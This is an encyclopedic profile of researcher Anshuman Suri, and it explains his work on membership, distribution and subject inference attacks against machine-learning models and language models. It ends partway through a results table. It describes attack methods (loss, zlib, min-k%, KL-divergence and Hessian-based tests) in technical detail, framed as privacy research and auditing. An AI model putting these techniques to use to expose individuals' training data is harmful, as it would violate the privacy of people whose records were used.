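# Anshuman Suri: research on privacy and security in machine learning, from the University of Virginia to Northeastern

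## Education, early career and the question Suri studies

Anshuman Suri is a computer scientist who works on privacy and security in machine learning, particularly what a trained model reveals about its training data. His best-known work is a 2024 paper, with Michael Duan as joint first author, on tests for whether a given text was in a language model's training data. In most settings, these tests barely do better than guessing. Suri calls the leakage they detect "near-random" in his dissertation, *Inference Privacy in Machine Learning*, which he finished the same year.

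Suri studied computer science at IIIT-Delhi, a technical university in India, from 2014 to 2018 and earned a B.Tech with honours. The CV on his website lists two periods at Microsoft in Hyderabad, first as an intern working on AI-powered game bots from May to July 2017, then as an applied scientist from May 2018 to July 2019. In August 2019 he moved to the University of Virginia for a doctorate under David Evans. From September to December 2021 he was also a remote research intern at Oracle, where he studied privacy and helped build systems for federated learning, in which several parties train one model together without pooling their data. His dissertation is dated 24 July 2024.

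That September he became a postdoctoral fellow under Alina Oprea at Northeastern University in Boston, where his subjects include AI agent security and language models that draw on document databases. His website still listed this post in April 2026, and *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, January 2026) also lists Northeastern as his affiliation.

### Before the doctorate

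Suri's first preprint, *Visual Themes and Sentiment on Social Networks To Aid First Responders During Crisis Events*, dates from 2016, halfway through his first degree. The bibliography *Anshuman Suri* lists it among at least 27 papers up to 2025. A conference paper on pictures of crises followed in 2017, with Prateek Dewan as first author and Ponnurangam Kumaraguru as senior author. Suri also wrote *Hardening Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Cascades* (2019) with Kumaraguru and two others. It is about defending image classifiers and similar networks against adversarial inputs, which have been altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gets them wrong. With Mayank Vatsa and Richa Singh, he worked on recognising disguised faces, which led to a system named A-LINK in 2019 and a successor, A2-LINK, in 2020. Both rely on active learning, in which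 the program picks the examples that a person should label, and A2-LINK adds adversarial noise.

Besides the face and crisis work, Suri's publications page lists four Microsoft papers about chatbots. They cover a system for handling small talk (2018); an entry in the SemEval-2019 language-analysis contest, subtitled *Think Twice Before Going Deep*; Icecaps (2019), an open-source toolkit for modelling conversation; and QnAMaker (2020), a tool for building a question-answering bot, in two minutes according to the paper's subtitle. In a profile from those years, SAI Conference's *Anshuman Suri*, he described his job as improving the quality and speed of language models and put adversarial attacks and defences first among his research interests.

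None of this work is about privacy, though the adversarial part is closely related. In *Seminar in Computer Security*, Oprea (2023) sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goal. Integrity attacks make a model wrong on a small set of chosen points, availability attacks ruin the whole model, and privacy attacks extract sensitive information. Adversarial inputs are the standard integrity attack, and Suri's first paper with Evans, *One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020), still belongs to that category. Most of what he published between 2021 and 2024 concerns privacy.

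### Why a trained model can leak its data

A hospital might train a model on patient records, keep the records secret and release the model. According to MIT's *Data Privacy and Security*, a set of course notes, owners usually release a model either by offering its internal numbers for download or by putting it behind a service that anyone can query. In both cases, the records stay private only if the model carries no usable trace of them, and models often do carry one.

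The trace comes from training, which gradually changes a model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, to reduce its loss. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a record. For a model that assigns probabilities to possible diagnoses, the usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct one. If the model gives the right diagnosis 98% for a patient in the training set and 70% for a similar patient outside it, the losses are 0.02 and 0.36.

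Training teaches a model some general patterns. A model that has learned what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray will do better on every patient with pneumonia, so this improvement does not reveal whose records were in the training data. The model also learns details particular to its training records, including their quirks and errors. This lowers the loss on those records alone, which leaks information about them. The leakage tends to grow when the model has many parameters for the amount of data, when training passes over the same records many times, and when a record is odd enough that general patterns do not cover it.

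An outsider who sees a low loss cannot tell from that alone whether the model trained on the record or the record is just easy. A model will have a low loss on a textbook case of pneumonia whether or not that case was in its training set. Much of the technical effort in this field goes into telling these two causes apart.

Learning that a record was in a model's training set can reveal something private, even though testing for a record normally requires having it already. UBC's *Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning Models* uses the standard example of a model trained on patients with a rare disease, where showing that somebody's record was in the data reveals that the person has the disease. A membership test can also serve as an audit, which probably matters more for Suri's work. Membership is about the least that a model could reveal about a record, so if a good attacker cannot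 tell whether a record was there, reconstructing its contents from the model should be harder still.

### The membership inference game

A membership inference attack is a test that tries to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. Researchers define success at it through a game between an attacker and a challenger, who holds the data:

1. The challenger draws a training set from some source of data and trains a model on it.
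2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads it picks a record at random from the training set, a member. On tails it draws a fresh record from the same source, a non-member.
3. The challenger shows the attacker this record, without the result of the coin flip, and gives the attacker access to the model.
4. The attacker guesses "member" or "non-member", and wins if the guess is right.

An attacker who ignores the model wins half the time. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker correctly flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly flags. The chance of winning is then ½ TPR + ½ (1 − FPR). Researchers rescale this so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1, which gives TPR − FPR, the attacker's advantage.

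This kind of game comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme counts as secure if an attacker who receives one of two known messages in encrypted form cannot tell which it is. Turning a vague worry such as "the model might leak" into a game means writing down every assumption, including who draws the data, what the attacker sees and what counts as winning. It also makes different worries comparable. If the coin flip determines which of two data sources is used, say one with 50% women or one with 70%, the game describes distribution inference. If it determines whether any data from a given person went into training, the game describes subject membership inference. Suri worked on both at Virginia, and his dissertation opens by setting out such games and proving relations between them.

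The phrase "from the same source" in step 2 matters because an attacker could otherwise win without consulting the model. If the members were news articles from 2020 and the non-members were articles from 2024, for example, the attacker could look for mentions of recent events. The UVA Security Research Group writes in a post, *Reassessing EMNLP 2024’s Best Paper*, that when members and non-members come from different distributions, success at separating them points to distribution inference, and not necessarily to membership inference.

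### Scores, thresholds and what counts as a good attack

In practice, an attack gives each record a score, which is higher for records that look more like members, and the attacker flags every record above a chosen threshold. The simplest score is the negative of the model's loss on the record. A lower threshold catches more members but also wrongly flags more non-members, so a single pair of true and false positive rates depends on the threshold as well as the attack.

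One way around this is to use the AUC, the area under the curve that plots true-positive rate against false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUC equals the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three members score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three non-members score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. The member scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs of a member and a non-member, so the AUC is about 0.67.

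AUC's weakness is that it averages over everyone, while a privacy attack may harm only a few people. An attack that identifies one member in ten with complete certainty and does no better than guessing on everyone else has an AUC of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which looks weak. An attack that is slightly better than guessing on everyone can have the same AUC. To tell them apart, researchers fix a low false-positive rate, such as 1%, and measure the share of members each attack catches. At 1%, the first attack catches almost 11% of members, while the second catches about 1.6% if the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width.

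The same measure can be applied to a test set of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The attacker raises the threshold until the attack flags only 10 non-members, a false-positive rate of 1%. At that threshold it also flags 12 members, a true-positive rate of 1.2%, which makes it close to useless. Flagging one record in a hundred at random would catch about 10 members, give or take three by chance, so catching 12 is not good evidence that the attack works. Of the 22 records it flags, 10 are mistakes. If it had flagged 300 members and the same 10 non-members, about 97% of the flagged records would have been members.

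Even that second attack would be unreliable outside the test set, where members are usually rare. If an attacker ran it on 10,000 patients, 100 of whom were in the training data, it would flag 30 members and 99 non-members, so more than three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. If it still identified 30% of members but wrongly flagged only one non-member in a thousand, it would produce 30 correct flags and about 10 false ones. This is why a decent average score is weak evidence of a real threat to anyone, and why researchers pay so much attention to how attacks perform at low false-positive rates.

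### What the attacker can see, and how to defend

The game did not specify what "access to the model" means, and the type of access affects which attacks are possible. With white-box access, the attacker can see the model's internal parameters, as can anyone who downloads an open model. With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries and look at the outputs. Oprea's course slides show those outputs as a label and, in some cases, the model's confidence in it. An attacker who already knows a record's correct label can compute the loss from the confidence the model gave that label, but a label alone reveals only whether the model got the record right. In his doctorate, Suri studied whether seeing the parameters helps an attacker who can already compute the loss, and concluded that the best possible attack does need them.

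The main defence with a mathematical guarantee is differential privacy. A training procedure is differentially private if swapping any one record for another changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Trainers usually achieve this by limiting how much each record can move the parameters and adding random noise, which lowers accuracy. In its strict form, differential privacy limits the true-positive rate of every membership inference attack, white-box or black-box, to at most e^ε times the false-positive rate.

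Suri also entered the MICO challenge, a membership inference contest associated with the security conference SaTML. Some of the target models were trained with differential privacy and some without. The organisers ranked entries by true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 10%, a looser limit than the 1% in the example above. Suri came second on the models trained on CIFAR, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, according to the UVA Security Research Group.

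## Doctoral research at Virginia: what models reveal about datasets, people and records, 2019–2024

Suri's dissertation studies leakage from trained models at three levels. A model can reveal something about the source of its training data, whether a particular person contributed data, or whether a particular record was included. Most of his Virginia papers address leakage at one of these levels. An exception is *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (SaTML 2024), which examines how researchers evaluate attacks that craft adversarial inputs without access to the model's internals.

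The common framework comes from a survey that Suri and Evans wrote with six Microsoft researchers: Ahmed Salem, Giovanni Cherubin, Boris Köpf, Andrew Paverd, Shruti Tople and Santiago Zanella-Béguelin. *SoK*, short for "systematisation of knowledge" (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), collected the privacy games in earlier papers and found that membership inference alone had several versions, with small differences that could change the results. For example, the game measures the risk to an average person if the challenger picks the record at random, but the worst case if the attacker picks it, because the attacker can choose an outlier.

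The survey covers five risks: membership inference, property inference, reconstruction of training records, attribute inference (filling in the unknown fields of a record), and telling apart two datasets that differ in one record, which is differential privacy written as a game. For every ordered pair of risks, Salem and colleagues either proved that protection against the first guarantees protection against the second or showed that no such general guarantee exists. For instance, protection against membership inference does not guarantee protection against reconstruction, partly because the two games give the attacker different capabilities. They also proved that a scenario previously described as a variant of membership inference is a combination of membership and property inference.

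### The source of the data

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on its own emails. An outsider with access to the filter might want to know whether 80% of those emails were negative in tone or only 50%, since many negative emails near the end of a financial quarter could be a sign of poor results. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, model this kind of question as a game. The game starts with a public source of data, here emails in general, and two public functions, G₀ and G₁, that each change its make-up. A coin flip decides which function the trainer applies before drawing the training set, and the attacker must work out from the model which one it was.

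Distribution inference is hard to separate from ordinary learning because a model must learn statistical facts about its source to be useful, as a spam filter does with emails. Membership inference has a fairly clear line between learning and leaking, since a good model need not depend on any single record. The definition of distribution inference addresses this difficulty by treating the original source as common knowledge, so that the only secret is the choice between G₀ and G₁. That makes the attack precise, but somebody still has to decide which properties are sensitive, because the definition applies equally well to harmless ones.

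Accuracy is a poor way to compare such attacks, since telling 20% women from 90% is much easier than telling 20% from 30%. Suri and Evans therefore convert accuracy into a number of records: how many would someone need to draw directly from the training source to do as well? Take two candidate shares, and let *r* be the larger of two ratios, the smaller share divided by the larger one and the same ratio for the remainders. They prove that nobody who sees *n* records can be right more often than ½ + ½√(1 − *r*ⁿ). Setting this equal to the attack's accuracy ω and solving for *n* gives

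*n*_leaked = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log *r*.

In one of the paper's examples, an attack distinguishes 50% from 52% with 95% accuracy. The two ratios are 0.50/0.52 ≈ 0.962 and 0.48/0.50 = 0.96, so *r* is the larger one, 0.962. The numerator is log 0.19 ≈ −1.66 and the denominator is about −0.039, so *n*_leaked is about 42. The same accuracy at distinguishing 50% from 100% corresponds to fewer than 3 records.

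These numbers are minimums, and for close shares they are far too low because the bound behind the formula is loose. Someone counting women in a random sample would need roughly 6,800 records to tell 50% from 52% with 95% accuracy. The measure is safer for comparing attacks on the same pair of shares than for estimating how much a model leaks in absolute terms.

By this measure, most of the attacks that Suri and Evans tried revealed only as much as one or two records would. Some were black-box tests based on the model's accuracy, which needed little computation. A white-box meta-classifier, a model that reads the parameters of other models, needed much more, because training it took 800 models for each candidate share. The better of the black-box tests outperformed it in about 30% of the experiments. Leakage was much higher for a model trained on hand X-rays to predict age and for one trained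 on a network of citations. When the attacker had to estimate the share of women in the X-ray data directly, without two candidates to choose from, the attack revealed as much as about 270 records would. Suri and Evans could not explain why these datasets leaked so much more.

Suri and Evans also checked a result from Karan Ganju and colleagues, who had reported 97% accuracy in telling census data with 38% women from census data with 65%. They came close to reproducing it with the original set-up. In that set-up, the attacker's data overlapped with the trainer's, and changing the share of women could also change the dataset's size or the balance of its labels. When they removed these factors, accuracy fell to 62%, so most of the original success apparently did not come from the share of women.

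### A stronger attack, and defences against it

The follow-up, Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, introduced a much better black-box attack. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and works as follows:

1. The attacker trains 50 local models on data with each candidate share, 100 in all.
2. The attacker picks a set of records, half from each version of the data, and collects the predictions of the target model and all the local models.
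3. For each local model, the attacker computes the KL divergence between its predictions and the target's, averaged over the records.
4. The attacker pairs local models from the two groups. Each pair votes for the group whose model is closer to the target, with more weight for a bigger difference.
5. The attacker adds up the votes from a random 80% of the pairs and guesses the winning group.

Suppose the target gives a record's two possible labels probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A local model that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.037, while one that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has a divergence of 0.105. The smaller divergence is evidence for the first model's group. One such comparison is weak evidence, but the attacker has thousands of them.

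On census data, this black-box attack distinguished training sets with 50% women from those with 20% with 89.8% accuracy, compared with 78.6% for the white-box meta-classifier and 53.4% and 50.0% for the two earlier black-box attacks. The meta-classifier was clearly better in two tests on celebrity photographs, including one where the property was the share of people with wavy hair. Anyone with white-box access can also run the black-box attack, so its higher accuracy on census data mainly shows that existing white-box methods made poor use of the model's parameters, not that the parameters hold little extra information.

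The attack assumes a lot about what the attacker knows, and Suri and colleagues relaxed these assumptions one at a time. They averaged accuracy over a range of shares, each compared with 50%. On the census data:

- With 5 local models per share instead of 50, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 73.0%.
- When the target returned only a label, with no probabilities, accuracy was 77.3%. The attacker treated each label as a 99% confident prediction.
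- Across several combinations of model types, accuracy averaged 86.9% when the attacker's models had a similar learning capacity to the target and 72.7% when they did not.

On the photographs, an attacker scored 71.0% instead of 85.3% when they used a ready-made network to process the images and the trainer built one from scratch. All of these attackers still had representative data from the same underlying source, which may be the least realistic assumption.

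Noise is the usual defence against leakage, but it worked poorly here. The table gives results for the census data, where the model predicted income. The third column is for an attacker who knows about the defence and trains the local models the same way.

| Defence | Attack accuracy | Attack accuracy when the attacker copies the defence | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | – | 77.9% |
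| Differential privacy, ε = 1.0 | 69.3% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 0.12 | 73.4% | 91.5% | 75.6% |
| Flipping 20% of training labels | 78.9% | – | 77.3% |
| Flipping 40% of training labels | 70.0% | – | 74.9% |
| Dropping records to balance the sexes | 56.7% | 80.4% | 77.5% |
| Repeating records to balance the sexes | 51.9% | – | 77.3% |

Differential privacy hides the contribution of each record, but the share of women is a property of the whole dataset. The defence seemed to help only because the target model had noise and the attacker's models did not. When the attacker used the same noise, the attack worked better than it did against an undefended model. Other kinds of noise mostly worked by making the model worse. With the photographs, Suri and colleagues trained models to resist adversarial inputs. Moderate amounts of this training raised the attack's accuracy slightly.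 The largest amount cut it to 58.9%, but also cut the model's accuracy at detecting smiles from 91.6% to 75.7%.

Re-sampling changes the property itself. A trainer whose data is 70% women can drop women's records or repeat men's until the shares are equal, then train the model on the balanced data. The models lost little accuracy overall, and with the X-rays, dropping records cut the attack's accuracy from 99.8% to 59.1%. But the trainer must know in advance which property to hide, and with the X-rays, re-sampling raised the precision of predictions for some groups and lowered it for others, by as much as 20%.

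In the paper's appendix, an attacker who copied the record-dropping procedure recovered none of the lost accuracy on the X-rays but most of it on the census data. The attack probably worked there because dropping records shrinks the training set, which affects predictions in a way the attacker can learn to recognise. The abstract's description of re-sampling as "highly effective" is too strong, because an informed attacker can sometimes get around the defence.

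Suri also worked on *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference* (CVPR 2023), which describes an attacker who tampers with a model before others adapt it to their own tasks, so that the adapted models leak more about the data used to adapt them.

### One person's data

Standard membership inference assumes that the attacker has the exact record being tested. Someone who wants to know whether a face-recognition company used a certain person's photographs is more likely to have other photographs of that person. Suri studied this situation with Pallika Kanani and Virendra Marathe of Oracle Labs and Daniel Peterson of Amazon. In *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022), they treat it as a case of distribution inference, in which one candidate source includes the person's data and the other does not.

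They focused mainly on federated learning between organisations such as hospitals or retailers. A patient may have records at several hospitals, so protecting each record, or each hospital's whole dataset, is different from protecting the patient. Their simpler attack takes samples of a person's data, counts how many have a loss below a threshold, and flags the person as part of the training data if the count is high enough. The attacker sets the threshold using a few people whose membership is already known. A second attack tracks the loss over training rounds but did only slightly better.

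The main experiment used handwritten letters and digits from 3,500 people. Suri and colleagues spread the data of half of them across 16 simulated organisations and kept the rest as non-members. They trained on half of each member's images and gave the attacker only images from the other half. The attack was right about 82% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of members caught, was 0.83. Flagging everybody would score about 0.67. An attacker who knew the membership of only five people could reach scores of up to 0.8. The risk was about as high when the organisations kept their data separate as when they pooled it.

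Differential privacy weakened the attack but also made the model less accurate. With ε = 4, protecting all of each person's data together cut the attack's accuracy to 65% and the model's from 91.9% to 81.5%. Protecting each organisation's entire contribution made the attack no better than guessing, but the model was only 41% accurate.

The attack was 50% accurate, no better than guessing, on a model trained to predict the next letter in Shakespeare's plays, where each "person" was a character. This was probably because the characters use the alphabet in much the same way. Handwriting is far more distinctive. In half of 720 simulated set-ups, the attack also did no better than guessing, while in the others its F1 score went as high as 0.95. The most exposed set-ups had many features per record, frequently repeated records, large models and long training. The 82% result is therefore a poor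 guide to how exposed people would be in a real group of hospitals.

### A single record

At the level of records, Suri examined theoretically whether an attacker gains anything from seeing a model's parameters. Alexandre Sablayrolles and colleagues had proved in *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) that, under certain conditions, the best possible attack does not need the parameters. Their proof assumes that training produces a given set of parameters with probability proportional to exp(−*L*/*T*), where *L* is the total loss on the training records and *T* reflects how random the training is. Adding a record then changes this probability only through the loss on that record, so an attacker who knows that loss, and can correct for how hard the record is in general, has all the useful information.

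In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (2024), Suri, Zhang and Evans argue that this assumption does not fit stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, in which each step is meant to lower the loss on a small random batch of records. The 2019 assumption suits a version in which the steps shrink towards zero and the trainer adds carefully chosen noise, but ordinary training takes steps of a noticeable size. Using recent mathematical work on such steps, they show that where training ends up also depends on the slope of the loss and on its curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes in each direction, and that an attacker needs the parameters to compute either one.

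The result assumes that training has settled near a minimum where the loss is roughly bowl-shaped, and that removing one record changes neither the curvature nor the lowest loss. The second assumption is doubtful for outliers, which are often the records most at risk. The proof does not establish how much better the best white-box attack is than the best black-box one.

The theory leads to a test called the Inverse Hessian Attack, after the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature. Its score for a record is

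ℓ/(1 + μ) − (*I*₁ + *I*₂ + *I*₃ + *I*₄)/λ,

where ℓ is the loss on the record, λ the step size and μ the fraction of each step that carries over into the next. Multiplying the record's slope by the inverse of the Hessian gives, roughly, the pull of that record on the parameters. *I*₁ measures the size of this pull, and *I*₂ measures how well it lines up with the pull of all the other training records. *I*₃ and *I*₄ come from a penalty on large parameters and hardly matter in practice. It looks odd that a higher loss should add to the score, but the subtracted terms tend to grow with the loss and outweigh it, so a low loss still points to membership.

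Suri and colleagues compared the new test with LiRA, a leading black-box attack. LiRA needs reference models, which are extra models used to estimate how the loss on a record usually behaves with and without that record in training. LiRA had 127 reference models in these experiments, and the new test had none. On a dataset of 80,000 shopping records, the new test reached an AUC of 0.703, against 0.644 for LiRA and 0.531 for the loss alone. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 13.7% of members, compared with 4.7% for LiRA. The results on images were closer, with the new test slightly ahead on pictures of clothing and slightly behind on handwritten digits.

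The comparison is uneven because the new test requires knowledge of every other record in the training set. To check whether this knowledge explained the gain, Suri and colleagues gave it to a black-box attack on a smaller version of the shopping data. That attack reached an AUC of 0.737, against 0.791 for the new test, which suggests that access to the parameters also helps. But when the attacker knew only 90% of the other records, the share of members the new test identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1% fell from 19% to 4%. Suri and colleagues therefore present the test as a tool for auditors, who can often see the training data, rather than as a threat from outsiders.

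For a small model, the test takes fairly little computing time. On the shopping data, preparing it took 43 minutes, while training LiRA's reference models took 192. Including that preparation, checking 1,000 records took about one hour with the test and three with LiRA. The trainer also doesn't have to set data aside for reference models. But the Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so even this network, with over 22,000 parameters, needs a matrix of about half a billion numbers. An approximate version avoids building the matrix and is almost as accurate, but it takes 85 seconds per record, or nearly a day for 1,000. On a deeper network, the approximate version also did much worse than LiRA, with an AUC of 0.691 against 0.843. Suri and colleagues raised its AUC to 0.768 by adjusting a setting used to invert the matrix, but they had no reliable way to choose that setting before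 an audit.

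## Testing whether membership inference works on language models, 2024–2026

Language models are difficult targets for membership inference because they are trained on hundreds of billions of words or more, usually in about one pass, and few outsiders can afford to train similar reference models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five attacks that don't require training reference models.

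### Five attacks on the Pile

Duan and colleagues mainly targeted Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia is an open family of models trained on the Pile, a public text collection with separate training and test parts. For each of seven sources in the Pile, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and GitHub code, they drew 1,000 members from the training part and 1,000 non-members from the test part, and cut each text to at most 200 words. They excluded non-members if more than 80% of their 13-word sequences also appeared in the training data.

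A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Its loss on a text, *L*(*x*), is −ln *p* averaged over the tokens, where *p* is the probability it gave the actual next token. The attacks build on this number, and for all five a low score points to membership:

- **Loss:** *L*(*x*).
- **Reference:** *L*(*x*) − *L*_ref(*x*), where *L*_ref is the loss under a second, already existing language model.
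- **Zlib:** *L*(*x*) / zlib(*x*), where zlib(*x*) is the size of the text in bytes after compression.
- **Neighbourhood:** *L*(*x*) minus the average loss on slightly altered copies of the text.
- **Min-k%:** the average of −ln *p* over only the *k*% of tokens that the model found least likely. Duan and colleagues used 20%.

The last four are meant to correct for how easy a text is to predict. A standard licence notice might have a loss of 0.5 under both the target and the reference model, which gives it a reference score of 0. An obscure biography with losses of 2.0 and 2.3 scores −0.3, so it looks more like a member even though its loss under the target model is higher.

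Outside the GitHub data, no attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any model. On Wikipedia, with the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss attack scored 0.516 and the reference attack 0.579. With 1,000 member and 1,000 non-member texts, chance typically moves an AUC by about 0.013, so 0.516 is hard to distinguish from guessing. The reference attack picked up a weak signal, but 0.579 was the best result from eight candidate reference models, the worst of which scored 0.510.

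The attacks did better on GitHub, where the zlib attack reached 0.690 against the largest model. Duan and colleagues suspect that their own filter caused this. Code is so repetitive that filtering out non-members that overlap heavily with the training data removes most ordinary files. The files left are unusual and therefore have a high loss.

They released their code and data as MIMIR, which many later papers use to test new attacks.

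### Two explanations for the failure

One explanation is that training only about once on a huge dataset leaves little trace of any single text. To test this, Duan and colleagues attacked copies of the Pythia models saved at different points in training. For most models, the attacks started near chance, improved quickly over the first few thousand steps and then slowly got worse. In another family of models, each trained on 55 billion tokens in total, the attacks worked better on models trained with more passes over the same data, from one pass up to 14.

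The other explanation is that non-members share so much text with the training data that they are hard to distinguish from members. On average, over 30% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia non-member also appear in the training data, and on GitHub the share is 77%. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with at most 20% overlap, the loss attack's AUC against the largest model rose from 0.516 to 0.666 on Wikipedia and from 0.506 to 0.780 on medical papers.

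The evidence for the first explanation is better. Filtering out overlap also selects texts that are unlike the training data, and these would have a high loss even if the model had memorised nothing. Duan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they do not recommend the filter for benchmarks. But MIMIR includes the filtered data, and later papers have used it to report results.

### Dates mistaken for membership

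Earlier papers had reported AUCs above 0.7 for similar attacks. Their non-members were usually texts published after the model's training data was collected, so the model could not have trained on them. Duan and colleagues tested this choice of non-members on Wikipedia, keeping members from before March 2020 and replacing the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. Against the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss attack's AUC rose from 0.516 to 0.680 and the reference attack's from 0.579 to 0.796.

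The scores were higher because the newer articles were easier to tell apart from the members, not because the model had memorised more. The model and the source of the members were the same, and the model had trained on neither set of non-members. The newer articles' average seven-word overlap with the training data was only 13.9%.

A loss threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the newer articles also fails on the original task, where it wrongly flags 9.8% of the non-members from the Pile. Duan and colleagues did not claim that dates explained all of the earlier results, since they could not recreate the exact data. The University of Virginia publicised the work in November 2024 under the headline *Common Way To Test for Leaks in Large Language Models May Be Flawed*.

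The problem was widespread. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, trained a simple classifier to separate members from non-members by counting words, without using any language model. On WikiMIA, a popular benchmark that splits Wikipedia texts by date, the classifier reached an AUC of about 0.99. The most useful words were years, such as 2014 and 2023. On a similar benchmark of books it reached 0.94, partly because of formatting differences such as "didn't" and "did not". They counted at least ten new attacks that researchers had tested on data of this kind.

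In November 2024, a paper with the same weakness won the best paper award at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. It proposed DC-PDD, an attack that adjusts each token's probability for how common the token is in general, and PatentMIA, a benchmark of patents split by date. In *Reassessing EMNLP 2024's Best Paper*, later published in the ICLR 2025 blog track, Suri and Pratyush Maini concluded that the method does not hold up.

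They ran two experiments. In the first, members and non-members both came from the Wikipedia part of the Pile, with no difference in dates. DC-PDD had an AUC of 0.542 on Pythia-6.9B, 0.492 on GPT-Neo-125M and 0.600 on GPT-NeoX-20B. The original paper had reported AUCs of 0.7 and higher. On the Pythia model, the plain loss attack scored 0.526 and a reference attack scored 0.618.

In the second experiment, Maini and Suri compared older Wikipedia texts from the Pile's validation data with newer ones from WikiMIA. The models had trained on neither set, so an attack that detects only membership should score 0.5. DC-PDD scored 0.667, 0.689 and 0.637 on the same three models. The loss attack scored between 0.636 and 0.671, so the false signal comes more from the data than from anything specific to DC-PDD. The two experiments show that DC-PDD responds to differences in date and does poorly without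 them. This makes its results on patents doubtful, but neither experiment used PatentMIA, so they don't measure how much dates inflated those results.

Maini and Suri also criticised the award, since researchers had already published warnings about splitting data by date. They argued that honouring such work discourages careful evaluation, sets a bad example and eventually makes awards less credible. Their technical criticism is well supported, while their claim about incentives is plausible but rests on a single case.

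### Stronger attacks

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Pandora's White-Box* that near-random results from five attacks that need little computation do not show that every attack must fail. They were objecting to a suggestion by Duan and colleagues that the difficulty might be inherent in how language models are trained. The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because Duan and colleagues had also written that stronger attacks might do better, though they doubted that such attacks could solve the problem of overlapping text.

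Wang and colleagues assumed a much better-informed attacker, who has the model's parameters, 10,000 texts known to be in the training data and 10,000 known not to be. For each text, they measured how strongly the loss would respond to small changes in each layer of the model, then trained a classifier on these measurements. On Pythia-1B, the classifier caught 22% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, while the loss attack caught 0.25%, which is worse than guessing.

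This is the strongest evidence against the view that membership inference finds nothing in pretrained models. But a classifier trained on labelled examples can learn any difference between the two groups, including differences unrelated to membership. The same four researchers later published a cleaner test, *CheckMIABench* (2026). It takes a copy of the model saved partway through training and treats text used in training before that point as members and text used after it as non-members. Because the trainers had shuffled all the text beforehand, the two groups should differ only in whether the saved copy had trained on them. Word-based classifiers that did not use the model scored between 0.490 and 0.505, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

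The benchmark's main results cover six published attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly above 0.5. This supports the original finding for attacks that need little compute. The six leave out the reference attack, which was the best of the original five. They also leave out the classifier from *Pandora's White-Box*, so it remains unclear how much of the 22% would hold on the cleaner data.

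In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, an experiment others could not afford. They ran LiRA, the attack Suri had used as a comparison in his work on model parameters, with 128 reference models per attack. They assigned texts to training sets at random, so the texts inside and outside a training set did not differ systematically in date or topic.

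When models were trained with one pass over a standard amount of data, the best AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model scored only 0.553, though AUC did not fall steadily with size. A strong attack can therefore find a signal that attacks using less compute miss, but the signal is small. Hayes and colleagues found that 287 of the 1,000 texts the attack rated most likely to be in a 140-million-parameter model's training data were not in it. In the version published at NeurIPS 2025, they add that randomness in training makes many of the decisions about single texts no more stable than a coin flip.

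Their results also support the explanation based on training. With the 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass over the data to 0.797 after ten. With a smaller model, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over all the data and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. All these models are tiny by current standards, and nobody has run the same experiment on a frontier model.

Membership inference has worked better on data used in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. Duan and colleagues found that texts from late in training were slightly easier to detect, and inferred that fine-tuning data may be more exposed. *Pandora's White-Box* measured this exposure. One simple attack, described in the SAFR AI Lab blog post *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs*, divides a text's loss under the fine-tuned model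 by its loss under the original. After one pass of fine-tuning over 1,000 texts, the attack had AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 and caught about 95% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. The original model is close to an ideal reference model, because it differs from the target only in the fine-tuning. If a hospital fine-tunes a public model on its patient records, an attacker can make the same comparison because the original model is available.

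### Gains reported on MIMIR

Researchers have reported better results on MIMIR with several newer attacks, but the scores mean little unless the reader knows which version of the data was used. The standard split uses the main experiment's 80% limit on overlap, and the low-overlap split uses a stricter 20% limit. The table compares Duan and colleagues' results for the loss attack on the 12-billion-parameter model with Meeus and colleagues' results for a word-counting classifier on the same splits.

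| Source | Standard split: word counts | Standard split: loss attack | Low-overlap split: word counts | Low-overlap split: loss attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.580 | 0.666 |
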